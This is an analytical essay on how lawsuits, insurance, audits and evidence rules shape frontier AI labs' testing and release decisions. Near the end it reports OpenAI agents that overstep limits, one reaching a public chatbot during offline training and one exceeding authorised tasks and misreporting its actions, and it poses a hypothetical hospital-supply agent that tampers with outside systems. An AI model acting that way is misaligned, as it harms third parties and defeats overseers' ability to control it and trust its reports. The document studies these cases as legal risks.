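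Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm its models cause, and that it may be unable to buy enough insurance. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes the company's warning that after a catastrophe no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover the loss. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic may delay, restrict or abandon a release if its evaluations or monitoring show that it needs to test more, and that doing so could hurt its competitive position and customer relations. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the company also admits that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release involves judgment calls it may get wrong.

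These warnings are weak evidence about how Anthropic makes decisions. Companies write risk factors largely to protect themselves. If the share price collapses after an accident and shareholders claim that the company misled them, it can point to the warning. Jay Ritter, an expert on public offerings, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Saying that a release *may* slip doesn't commit Anthropic to anything, but it does prepare investors for a delay, which could make one easier for managers to defend. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety in order to look like a normal company.

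The warnings also focus on losses to investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that the company says little about the risks to everyone else. This is because the filing is meant to inform investors, and harm to other people matters to an investor only if it leads to a lawsuit against the company, a regulation or a lost customer. Liability law is one of the ways such harm can affect the company.

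Descriptions of past incidents are more informative than general warnings, because a company can mislead investors by presenting something that has already happened as only a possibility. In its filing, Anthropic describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated its coding tool in September 2025 to try to break into roughly 30 targets, and succeeded in a few cases.

The prospectus is also relevant to Ramakrishnan's argument about lawyers. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company is liable for a seriously misleading statement in a prospectus even if the mistake was innocent. That is close to strict liability, yet lawyers dominate the drafting. The comparison is imperfect, because directors and the banks selling the shares can escape liability by showing that they investigated carefully, and lawyers can help them do that. But it suggests that a company's lawyers can keep their influence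 under strict liability if the law gives individual decision-makers a defense based on care.

OpenAI filed confidentially for its own offering in June 2026, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*, so outsiders cannot yet compare its filing with Anthropic's. They should be able to eventually, because a company must publish its S-1 and all earlier confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting to investors, as AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* explains. The drafts could show which warnings a company added after an incident or a lawsuit, which would be better evidence than the length of the final list of warnings.

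### Customers who want an indemnity

A business that builds on a lab's model may worry about being sued over the model's output. It can ask the lab for an indemnity, a promise to defend the customer in court and pay any damages. If the lab refuses, the customer can buy from a competitor.

Copyright indemnities spread through the industry in about six months. Adobe offered one to business users of its image generator in June 2023, while artists and authors were suing AI companies over training data. Microsoft followed in September, Google in October, OpenAI in November and Anthropic in December. Microsoft's promise applied only to customers who kept its content filters and other safeguards on. An indemnity can therefore move the cost to the vendor and also make customers more careful.

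The speed suggests that competition for customers can change a lab's contracts faster than courts can settle a legal question. It is much less clear that competition changed the models. In Tsoy's analysis, moving existing liability from customers to the provider raises the provider's fee and leaves safety investment unchanged. An indemnity might still improve safety if customers cannot judge the risk themselves, because a lab with a safer model could then offer one more cheaply than its rivals. These indemnities cover intellectual property, so they would not protect a hospital whose patient died after a model gave bad advice.

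Customers may soon ask labs to bear more of the losses from AI, because insurers are seeking to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of these requests, according to a press report cited in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Large customers may be able to insist. Five of them supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, Financial Express reports. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*, which describes an earlier draft of the prospectus, reports that many big clients had no long-term contract. Anthropic warns that customers could demand extra contractual protection, but it ties this risk to its dispute with the Pentagon, not to injuries, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

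### Reputation and staff

The claim that bad publicity deters companies more than damages do rests partly on a 1993 paper by the economists Jonathan Karpoff and John Lott, which Ramakrishnan cites. They measured how far companies' share prices fell on news that they had been accused or convicted of fraud, then subtracted the fines, damages and legal costs that investors could expect. The remainder is an estimate of the value of lost reputation, meaning lost future sales and higher prices from lenders and suppliers. Karpoff and Lott found that it made up most of the fall in value.

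*The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) examined 585 companies that US regulators had pursued for misstating their finances. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, and the estimated loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times as large as all the legal penalties combined.

Those victims were investors, who could refuse to trust the company again, a power that strangers don't have. In a 2005 paper on companies that had broken environmental laws, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly found that share prices fell by roughly the amount of the legal penalties, leaving little sign of a separate reputational loss. A lab whose chatbot harms its own users should therefore expect a much larger reputational penalty than one whose model helps a criminal attack a company with no connection to the lab. For the second lab, most of the financial pressure to prevent harm may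 have to come from damages.

AI may be an exception, because the public could react strongly to any serious accident. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic warns investors that an incident involving another company's model could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives each lab a reason to want its competitors to be careful. It also weakens each lab's own incentive to be careful, since its competitors would bear part of the damage from its mistakes.

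Researchers can hurt a lab by leaving, because it depends on a small number of them and its rivals would gladly hire them. Anthropic lists the loss of key employees among its risks. Direct evidence that lawsuits drive researchers away is lacking, but former employees have tried to influence investors. Ramakrishnan cites a *Wired* report from May 2026 in which former OpenAI staff warned that xAI's poor safety record could complicate the public offering of its owner, SpaceX. SpaceX's shares rose 19 percent on their first day of trading in June, according to Business Today.

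## Does the prospect of a lawsuit lead to more testing and better records, or less?

The threat of a lawsuit gives a lab reasons both to test more and to test less. A safety test gives the lab a chance to fix its model, and it leaves a record of what the staff found. If the model later injures someone, the lab can use that record to show a jury that it looked for the danger and dealt with it, but the injured person can use it to show that the lab knew about the danger and released the model anyway.

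### What a test record can prove

Suppose that a week before a release, testers report in writing that a chatbot discourages suicide in short conversations but often stops doing so after an hour. If the lab delays the release and fixes the model, the report becomes good evidence of reasonable care.

If the lab releases the model unchanged and a user dies after a long conversation, the family can use the same report throughout most of the case. It shows the lab could foresee the harm, which makes the release look careless. It helps prove causation, because the model had already behaved this way in testing. It may also support punitive damages, which a plaintiff in California can win by proving with clear and convincing evidence that the defendant consciously disregarded other people's safety.

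When the defendant is a company, California also requires that an officer, director or managing agent shared in that disregard. A report that reaches the chief executive is therefore more damaging to the company in court than one that stays with the testers. This gives the company a reason to keep such reports from its leaders, which conflicts with the directors' *Caremark* duty to stay informed of serious risks.

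If the lab never ran the test, the family can still argue that it should have, because negligence covers dangers that a careful company would have discovered. But they would have to show what the test would have found, probably with an expert's help. Ramakrishnan notes that such experts may be hard to find, since most of the leading experts work inside the labs, and many outside specialists used to work there and may still own shares. Punitive damages are also harder to win when nobody at the company had noticed the danger.

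Even without lawsuits, companies have some reason to avoid bad news, because an alarming test result can put off customers. Ramakrishnan argues that liability strengthens that reason, and that regulators in other industries counteract it by requiring tests and reports. He writes that AI developers face no such regime, but this is no longer entirely true. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a risk framework, and the EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial tests. Both laws still leave labs a lot of choice about which dangers to look for and how hard to look.

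### When ignorance is cheaper

In this invented example, a lab gains by not testing. A new model has a 20 percent chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 million in harm. A $1 million test would certainly reveal the flaw, and repairing it would cost $30 million, mostly in sales lost during the delay. If the lab never tests, the victims have little evidence and can expect to recover only $20 million in total. If the lab finds the flaw and releases the model anyway, the victims will probably win, perhaps with punitive damages, and the lab can expect to pay $120 million.

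A lab that finds the flaw will repair it, because the repair costs $30 million and leaving the flaw would cost $120 million. Testing therefore costs $1 million plus a 20 percent chance of a $30 million repair, or $7 million on average. Not testing carries a 20 percent chance of paying $20 million, or $4 million on average. The lab skips the test, although testing and repairing would prevent an average of $20 million in harm.

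The table changes one feature of the example at a time.

| Change | Average cost of testing | Average cost of not testing | Lab's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $7 million | $4 million | No test |
| Repair costs $10 million | $3 million | $4 million | Test |
| Victims recover half their loss from a lab that never tested | $7 million | $10 million | Test |
| A clean result saves $5 million on other claims | $3 million | $4 million | Test |
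| Courts double the damages for failing to investigate | $7 million | $8 million | Test |

With the original figures, the lab tests only if the repair would cost less than $15 million, although society would benefit from the test at any repair cost up to $95 million.

Keeping the report out of court would still not make testing worthwhile for the lab, because testing would then cost it $5 million on average, compared with $4 million for not testing. It would also remove a reason to repair any flaws found, since plaintiffs could no longer read the report. A lab that had to test anyway, perhaps because a regulator required it, would expect to pay the victims only $20 million, so it would release the flawed model rather than spend $30 million repairing it.

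The way a lab releases a model also affects how much evidence exists. Ramakrishnan notes that a lab running the model on its own servers can log what each user asks it to do. If the lab instead publishes the weights, a criminal can run the model on his own machine, and the victims of his cyberattack may never be able to show which model he used. A lab worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to publish the weights, even though that makes the model easier to misuse.

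He thinks strict liability would make this worse. Under negligence, a lab has a reason not to publish the weights, because a jury might decide that publishing them was itself careless. He sees no similar reason under strict liability. He seems to overstate the difference. A negligence claim also fails if the victims cannot identify the model, and under strict liability a more dangerous release would still cause more injuries, so the lab would pay for each additional injury that victims traced to its model.

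Strict liability changes which records a lab would fear most. Plaintiffs would no longer need evidence about the lab's decisions to win compensation. Evidence that the model can cause a certain kind of harm would become more damaging, because it would prove most of their case. Ramakrishnan therefore thinks the problem is worse under negligence in one respect and under strict liability in another.

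### Test records in the *Raine* case

Adam Raine's family alleges in its lawsuit that OpenAI cut months of planned safety tests to a week, and OpenAI cites its published scorecard in its defense. The allegation remains unproven, but the dispute shows how each side can use test records.

The family's argument depends on tests that OpenAI allegedly planned and then cut short, not on whether OpenAI had found the danger. If a court accepts that argument, a lab that plans three months of testing and stops after a week could be worse off than one that planned only a week. It would also help the family if the staff whom Altman allegedly overruled had asked for more time in writing. A lab that saw this risk could give its testers the time they ask for, or it could encourage them to ask in person so that there is no written record.

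The scorecard helps OpenAI only if the tests covered what went wrong. Relying on it invites questions about what the tests measured, who set the passing mark and whether they included conversations as long as Raine's. The family will want the detailed results, which could support either side.

Monitoring creates records too. The family alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of Raine's messages for self-harm and that nobody intervened. If that is true, the flags are evidence that the company could have known he was in danger. A company with no monitoring would have no flags to hand over, though it might still be liable. Ramakrishnan argues that courts should be able to hold a developer liable for not installing readily available monitoring that would have detected strong signs of a user's distress. That would make going without monitoring more expensive, at least once such monitoring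 is common.

Plaintiffs have a reason to look for records like these even when they don't have to prove carelessness, because evidence of bad conduct can increase the award. Ramakrishnan notes that many other complaints against OpenAI over suicides or killings contain similar allegations about rushed testing.

### Routing the work through lawyers

Once a lab reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must keep the relevant records, including unfavorable reports, and a court can punish it for destroying them. But the lab can try to create records in a form that plaintiffs cannot obtain.

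In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential messages between its staff and lawyers that seek or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine gives some protection to documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit. If a lab's law firm hires the testers and receives their report, the lab may be able to keep that report from plaintiffs.

Privilege protects what is communicated to a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. In *Upjohn v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court protected what employees had told their company's lawyer, but opponents could still question the employees about the same events. A plaintiff could ask a tester under oath how the chatbot behaved in long conversations, but without the report she might not know to ask.

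Having a lawyer arrange ordinary business work also doesn't protect it from disclosure in a lawsuit. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm brought in the security company Mandiant to investigate. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report, because the bank would have needed a similar investigation even without a lawsuit. Mandiant already had a contract with the bank for this kind of work, and the bank had shared the report with about fifty employees and four regulators. A lab that tests every model before release would have the same difficulty claiming that its tests were legal work. It would have a stronger claim for an investigation that its lawyers ordered after a death.

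Companies can respond to such rulings by making their investigations less useful. Schwarcz, Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than sixty people for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to recommend improvements and limited who inside the company could see the findings. This protects the company in court, but the engineers who have to secure the system may never learn what went wrong. It is unclear whether frontier labs treat safety tests this way, and privilege would make the practice hard to detect.

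Secrecy also limits how a lab can defend itself in court. A company generally cannot show a jury the favourable part of a privileged investigation and withhold the rest. A lab that cites its testing in its defence, as OpenAI does, has to let the other side examine that testing.

### Do good records lower the bill?

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that thorough documentation can lower a responsible developer's liability, because US courts consider what was reasonable and not only what was common. It cites a 1932 decision about a tugboat that had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly went without one, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo lost. Similarly, a lab that skips a cheap, well-known test cannot rely entirely on the defense that its competitors skip it too. A lab that follows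 a voluntary standard, such as the AI risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, can use its records to show that it acted reasonably.

Kierans and colleagues rely mainly on a study of nuclear power by Decker and Rauhut. Its research with judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good records of how an operator manages risk can significantly reduce its liability and make insurance and finance easier to get. They also point to aviation, where software makers must document their work throughout a program's life so that regulators can audit it.

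This evidence applies only partly to AI. Nuclear operators and aircraft makers answer to regulators who demand detailed records, so their lawyers cannot advise them not to create any. Judges' and lawyers' views about what would help a defendant are also weaker evidence than a comparison of actual verdicts. And formal procedures do not guarantee that a company will look for bad news. Kierans and colleagues themselves describe research that found that Japan's system of nuclear oversight before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged people to overlook uncomfortable knowledge while they followed the official procedures.

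They recommend that developers record their decisions to accept a risk and explain the reasons. This record would help a lab that had good reasons, but it would give plaintiffs their best evidence against a lab that accepted a serious danger to meet a launch date.

The disagreement with Ramakrishnan is smaller than it looks, because good records protect a lab that expects clean results or cheap repairs but increase the legal risk for a lab that expects to find a problem it cannot or will not fix. Frontier labs often expect to find such problems, since they have no complete fix for some known weaknesses, such as users talking a model out of its safeguards. For those risks, Ramakrishnan's worry seems better founded.

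### Making ignorance more expensive

A legislature can encourage a lab to test and keep records by making it legally riskier not to. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive does this by making it easier for victims to win without the company's records. It applies to products that companies put on the EU market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between the two, but they do not have to prove carelessness.

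An injured person first has to present enough evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order the company to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use, or if it broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the injured person needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

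The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, so a lab that never tested its chatbot in long conversations has no results to withhold. The rule on complexity partly closes this gap, because a lab facing a presumption that its model was defective would want test results to rebut it.

Another provision discourages ignorance more directly. A company can escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence. The standard is objective, so a lab cannot use the defence by saying that its own staff did not know. The directive also creates no punitive damages, so proof of what the staff knew increases the damages less than it would in the United States.

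The directive is narrower than US negligence law in other ways. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property or the loss of personal data files. If an AI agent disabled a company's network, the company would have to rely on national law. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help victims with other claims, but abandoned it in early 2025.

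US judges could make records more valuable without new legislation. Ramakrishnan suggests that when a model malfunctions badly, for example by encouraging a user to kill himself, a judge might require the developer to prove it was not negligent. A developer without test records would struggle to prove this.

He also suggests laws that legislatures might consider. A developer that lost a lawsuit would pay extra damages to the victim or the government if it had not discovered and disclosed the harm. It would also pay extra if it had not hired competent independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not hired such investigators. The company could also face penalties for not using a precaution that a comparable developer had adopted, if that precaution might have prevented the catastrophe.

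Extra damages can work only if victims win often enough. In the example above, doubling the damages was enough to make the lab test. If victims could recover only $10 million from a lab that never tested, the average cost of not testing would fall to $2 million, and courts would have to multiply the damages by more than 3.5 to make the lab test. Claims are harder to prove when a lab hasn't tested, so the extra damages would have to be largest where a lab had left the least evidence. Ramakrishnan doubts that any of these changes would be enough.

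### Audits as a defence

Lawmakers can also offer labs legal protection for letting outsiders check their work. An early draft of California's SB 813 would have given a developer a defence in injury cases if a state-approved private organisation had certified its model. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the plaintiff could try to disprove (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

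Neither protection remained in the final law, which entered the state's statutes on September 9, 2026. It provides only that an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. Audits are voluntary, and the state has until January 1, 2028 to set the criteria for approving auditors as "independent verification organizations". A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive.

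The final clause may change little in court. Defendants can usually already offer evidence that they followed a recognised standard, and plaintiffs can already argue that the standard was too weak. The law also defines a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. A plaintiff could reply that good internal controls are weak evidence that the model was safe. A lab deciding whether to pay for an audit in California can therefore expect some help with its defence, but no guarantee of protection.

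Connecticut goes somewhat further. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes a pilot programme there under which the state can approve up to five auditing organisations. Their certification would help a company in court but not fully protect it.

The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to undergo audits. Licensed organisations would assess whether each company's plans adequately reduce catastrophic risk, according to BillTrack50. The draft that preceded the bill included a liability shield for the auditors, IAPP's *A View from DC* reported in June 2026. The shield might persuade more firms to become auditors, but they have less reason to be careful if nobody can sue them over a careless report. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September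 and that its sponsor hoped for one in November.

### Who picks the auditor?

If developers choose and pay their auditors, they have a reason to choose lenient ones. An auditor that fails a lab's model may lose next year's contract to a competitor. Weil compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies selling securities could shop for the agency that offered the best rating. He thinks a liability shield would make this worse, because the lab would work to earn the certificate instead of looking for any cheap way to reduce risk. If the standard didn't cover long conversations, a certified lab would have no legal reason to test its model in them.

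Supporters of private auditing, such as Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the approach and sponsored SB 813, reply that under the FRONTIER Act the government could revoke an auditor's licence if its work proved unreliable in practice. Weil answers that the government would need enough expertise to second-guess technical judgments and enough independence to resist powerful companies. If it had both, there would be less reason to hand the work to private firms. He would rather give the job to insurers, who lose money when they underestimate a risk.

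Evidence from pollution audits suggests that changing who hires and pays auditors can make their reports much more accurate. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. Rechecking an AI audit would be harder, because competent testers are more likely to disagree about whether a model is safe than about a smokestack reading.

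California adopted only part of this remedy. Under SB 813, an approved auditor must manage conflicts of interest and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result. The developer can still choose and pay the auditor, so an auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms and wait before moving to or from a job at a lab. A separate body would inspect the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation, much as a US oversight board inspects the accountants who audit public companies. The paper also proposes four levels of audit. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while at the highest the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company. The two highest levels are not yet feasible. A court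 that accepts an audit as evidence of care would need to know how much the auditor could check for itself.

Ramakrishnan notes that leading independent testing organisations also depend on the labs' voluntary cooperation to examine their models, which gives them a strong reason not to offend the labs. A legal right of access would reduce that pressure. Anthropic has proposed such a rule, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of California's *SB 813* (2026). Large developers would have to give an independent evaluator an unredacted copy of their latest risk report and access to their most capable models. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims. A lab could not keep such criticism off the record by telling its own staff to write less down, though it would still choose the evaluator.

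## How would liability enter the decisions to train and release a model?

A lab decides whether to train a model and whether to use it internally. It then decides whether to offer the model to a few vetted users, to everyone through a monitored service, or as weights that anyone can download. The legal risk changes with each decision because each endangers different people and leaves the lab with a different amount of control.

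| Choice | Possible victims | Likely claims | Control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not train | None | None | No model to control |
| Train and use internally | Outsiders the model reaches | Negligence, computer-access laws | Full, unless the model escapes or someone steals it |
| Release to vetted users | The same, plus the users and their customers | Negligence, contract, perhaps products liability | The lab can withdraw access, but not a copy of the weights |
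| Release through a monitored service | Members of the public and anyone they use the model to attack | Negligence, consumer law, perhaps products liability | The lab can watch use, close accounts and update the model |
| Release the weights | The same, with fewer working safeguards | Negligence, and products liability if the release was commercial | None over copies already downloaded |

### From training to open weights

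A lab that does not train a model owes nothing for it, even to people the model would have helped. Once it trains one, it may face copyright claims over the data, and it has weights that others may try to steal. Weil accepts that labs may be unable to keep out hackers working for a foreign government. Negligence law covers careless storage, though, and Ramakrishnan cites a 2008 case in which Florida's Supreme Court held that whoever possesses anthrax owes a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. A lab whose weights were stolen despite excellent security would probably win such a case, unless the court thought it should never have trained such a dangerous model.

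Ramakrishnan gives an example of how products liability can miss harm from a model deployed internally. A lab keeps a model for its own use and has it post on online message boards to persuade people to buy access to the lab's other chatbots. The model assures a delusional man there that his suspicions about his brother are right, and the man attacks his brother. The lab never sold or distributed the model, so the brother has no products liability claim even if the law treats software as a product. The brother can still sue for negligence, because the lab owed reasonable care to anyone it foreseeably endangered.

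If strict products liability, which covers only released products, became the main rule for AI, a lab could avoid it by keeping its strongest model in-house. Labs already have a reason to do that, since they use their models to speed up their own research. Negligence applies before and after a release, so a lab would gain less under that rule by keeping a model in-house. But carelessness with an internal model is hard to prove, because outsiders may not know the model exists.

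Ramakrishnan doubts that courts should close the gap by extending products liability, which makes every seller in the chain of distribution liable for a defect. If courts applied it to free releases, a hobbyist who downloaded a lab's weights and built a small app could owe damages for a flaw in the lab's model.

Releasing a model to vetted users lets a lab limit misuse while it learns more about the model. Anthropic gave one powerful model first to selected parties, including organisations responsible for critical infrastructure. This can give them time to fix weaknesses before attackers have the same tool. OpenAI asks users to verify their identity if they want to use its models for high-risk cybersecurity work.

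The lab then has to choose its users carefully. In another of Ramakrishnan's examples, a lab gives a copy of a dangerous model to an outside testing organisation, where a malicious insider steals it. The lab would have discovered the problem if it had checked the organisation properly. The lab sold nothing, so products liability again does not apply, but negligence does.

A monitored service gives the lab the most control over a model that the public can use. The lab can look for suspicious requests, block a user and retrain the model when a flaw appears. This reduces harm, but it also gives plaintiffs more to criticise, because the lab could be careless on any day that the service runs. A user's family might argue that staff should have noticed the user's distress or fixed a known flaw sooner.

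Once a lab publishes a model's weights, it cannot repair or recall the copies, and anyone with modest technical skill can train the safeguards out of them. Open release also has safety benefits, because outside researchers can study the model's internals, which they generally cannot do through a monitored service.

A lab's motive for releasing a model's weights may determine which legal claims victims can bring. If the lab gives the weights away to win customers for its other products, Ramakrishnan thinks a court could treat the release as commercial and apply products liability. Without such a motive, products liability almost certainly would not apply, although the model could do the same damage. Negligence covers both releases, provided the victim can show which model the attacker used.

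### Can a court condemn the choice to build?

Economists distinguish between the care level, which is how carefully someone carries out an activity, and the activity level, which is how much of it they do. Negligence cases are usually about the care level. In Weil's comparison with a driver, the court considers how carefully the person drove, but not whether they should have made the trip.

In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, Weil argues that this limit would protect AI labs in the cases that matter most. Some failures come from behavior that current science cannot predict or prevent. If no known precaution would have helped, he writes, a court cannot identify anything the lab should have done.

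Ramakrishnan replies that the lab could have kept the model off the market, and that courts can hold it negligent for failing to do so. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 case about a cricket ball that hit a passer-by, an English judge similarly wrote that nobody should play cricket on a ground where it can't be played without creating a substantial risk.

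Courts sometimes refuse to hear such arguments. They accept the ordinary risks of driving because society does, and they may leave regulators to decide whether to ban a product. Ramakrishnan sees no comparable social acceptance of releasing a dangerous AI system. He adds that a lab would risk punitive damages if it defended a release by saying it could not reduce the danger.

A hypothetical case shows where each of them is right. A lab builds an agent that orders supplies for hospitals. Its tests show that on rare occasions the agent tampers with other companies' systems to finish a task, and no known method removes the behavior. The lab installs every safeguard its competitors use and releases the agent. Months later, the agent disables a drug supplier's system, and patients are injured because they miss their medicine.

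Under Weil's reading of negligence law, the patients would lose because they cannot name a missing safeguard. Ramakrishnan's reading would let them argue that the release itself was careless, and a jury could agree. Ramakrishnan has the better argument on these facts because the lab knew of the danger, much as the drug company did in *Lance*.

Blaming the release also makes causation easier to prove. If the patients claim that the lab should have tested more, they must show that more testing would have prevented their injuries. Weil considers this a serious obstacle, because nobody can trace how an AI model reached a decision. If they blame the release instead, they can argue that the agent could not have disabled the supplier's system without it. Ramakrishnan points out that judges often require less proof of causation when carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a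 federal appeals court held that if an act is negligent because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the act caused it.

Suppose instead that the lab tested thoroughly and the agent never misbehaved during the tests. The patients would have to argue that nobody should release so capable an agent while its failures remain unpredictable. That would imply that most of the industry is acting unreasonably, including the competitors whose practices courts use to judge what is reasonable. A judge might well leave such a decision to the legislature. Weil's criticism is aimed at failures like these, and it is much stronger here.

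Labs would also make different decisions under the two views. Suppose releasing the agent would earn the lab $300 million and be worth another $500 million to other people. In the table, a liable lab is assumed to pay for all the harm.

| Expected harm | Best for society | Strict liability | Negligence, if courts judge only precautions | Negligence, if courts also judge the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
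| $200 million | Release | Release | Release | Release |
| $400 million | Release | Withhold | Release | Release |
| $900 million | Withhold | Withhold | Release | Withhold |

Ramakrishnan's version of negligence, in the last column, gives the best result in every row, but only if the jury estimates both the harm and the benefits correctly. That is hard for jurors who have just heard from an injured patient. Under strict liability, they would only have to measure the harm that occurred. But strict liability blocks a useful release in the second row. Weil, like Shavell, would solve this with subsidies.

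Without new legislation, strict liability would apply only if a court found frontier AI development abnormally dangerous. To qualify, an activity must be uncommon, and its risk must remain highly significant even when people take reasonable care. Weil thinks frontier AI development clearly meets the first condition, because so few companies can afford the computing power, so the dispute would be about the second.

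A court may soon have to consider whether some AI development should continue. On November 12, 2026, nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) in California, seeking to freeze the development of advanced AI that can escape human control. They argue that the companies have no realistic way to stop the catastrophes their own executives predict (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*). Stopping five companies' work before an accident is a much larger step than awarding damages after one, so the suit could fail even if Ramakrishnan is right about negligence.

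### The price of a four-week delay

A lab that has built a model is more likely to delay it than to abandon it. Anthropic reportedly took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $183 million a day. If holding back a model for four weeks loses 5 percent of revenue over that period, the delay costs about $256 million. Lower expected liability alone would cover that cost only if the delay cut the chance of a $10 billion judgment by at least about 2.6 percentage points.

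The revenue figure comes from Bloomberg, as quoted in thezvi. Anthropic's S-1 does not state it, but it is consistent with the filing, in which revenue for the year to September comes to about $35 billion. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter growth at 45 percent, which implies second-quarter revenue of about $11.6 billion. That leaves $6.6 billion for the two quarters before, which is plausible for a fast-growing company with revenue of $4.6 billion in all of 2025. The 5 percent loss and the $10 billion judgment are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them.

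| Change | Cost of the delay | Necessary cut in the chance of a judgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | $256 million | 2.6 points |
| Delay lasts 12 weeks | $767 million | 7.7 points |
| Delay forgoes 20 percent of revenue | $1.02 billion | 10.2 points |
| Judgment is $1.5 billion | $256 million | 17 points |
| Lab pays the judgment five years later | $256 million | 4.1 points |
| Lost sales count only at an 11 percent profit margin | $28 million | 0.3 points |

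The last row uses the adjusted operating margin that thezvi reports for the quarter, which assumes that Anthropic's costs would fall in step with its sales. But the company cannot cancel most of its cloud computing contracts, so it would have to pay for the computers even if they sat idle. The delay would therefore probably cost much closer to $256 million, unless Anthropic could put the idle computers to good use. The company held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it could easily afford the delay.

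Some accidents never lead to a judgment. Suppose a $10 billion accident has a one-in-four chance of leading to a judgment for that amount. To be worth its cost to the lab, the delay must cut the chance of the accident by 10.2 percentage points. A delay that cut it by 5 points would prevent $500 million in expected harm but save the lab only $125 million in expected damages, so the lab would release the model on time.

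Delaying a release reduces the risk only if the lab uses the time to fix something. Liability is therefore more likely to delay a model with a specific, repairable fault than one its developers have only general worries about.

### Why OpenAI held back in September 2026

OpenAI held back twice in September 2026, for different reasons. On September 20, an agent in training reached a public chatbot, although OpenAI had designed the training run to stay offline. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most powerful models until it had better precautions.

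On September 28, news broke that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a different model that it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done. It also did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Mint reports that the model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

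Press accounts of the two decisions do not mention liability among OpenAI's reasons. That is weak evidence that it played no part, because a company's lawyers are unlikely to want it to say publicly that it expected to lose a lawsuit. The faults Jain described are also legal risks, so a safety engineer and a lawyer could both have advised against the release. An agent that exceeds its authority might enter someone else's computer system, and one that misreports its actions might hide the damage.

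Jain also said that OpenAI sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Worry about lawsuits would explain that, but so would worry about losing customers or hurting people. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where it can do harm.

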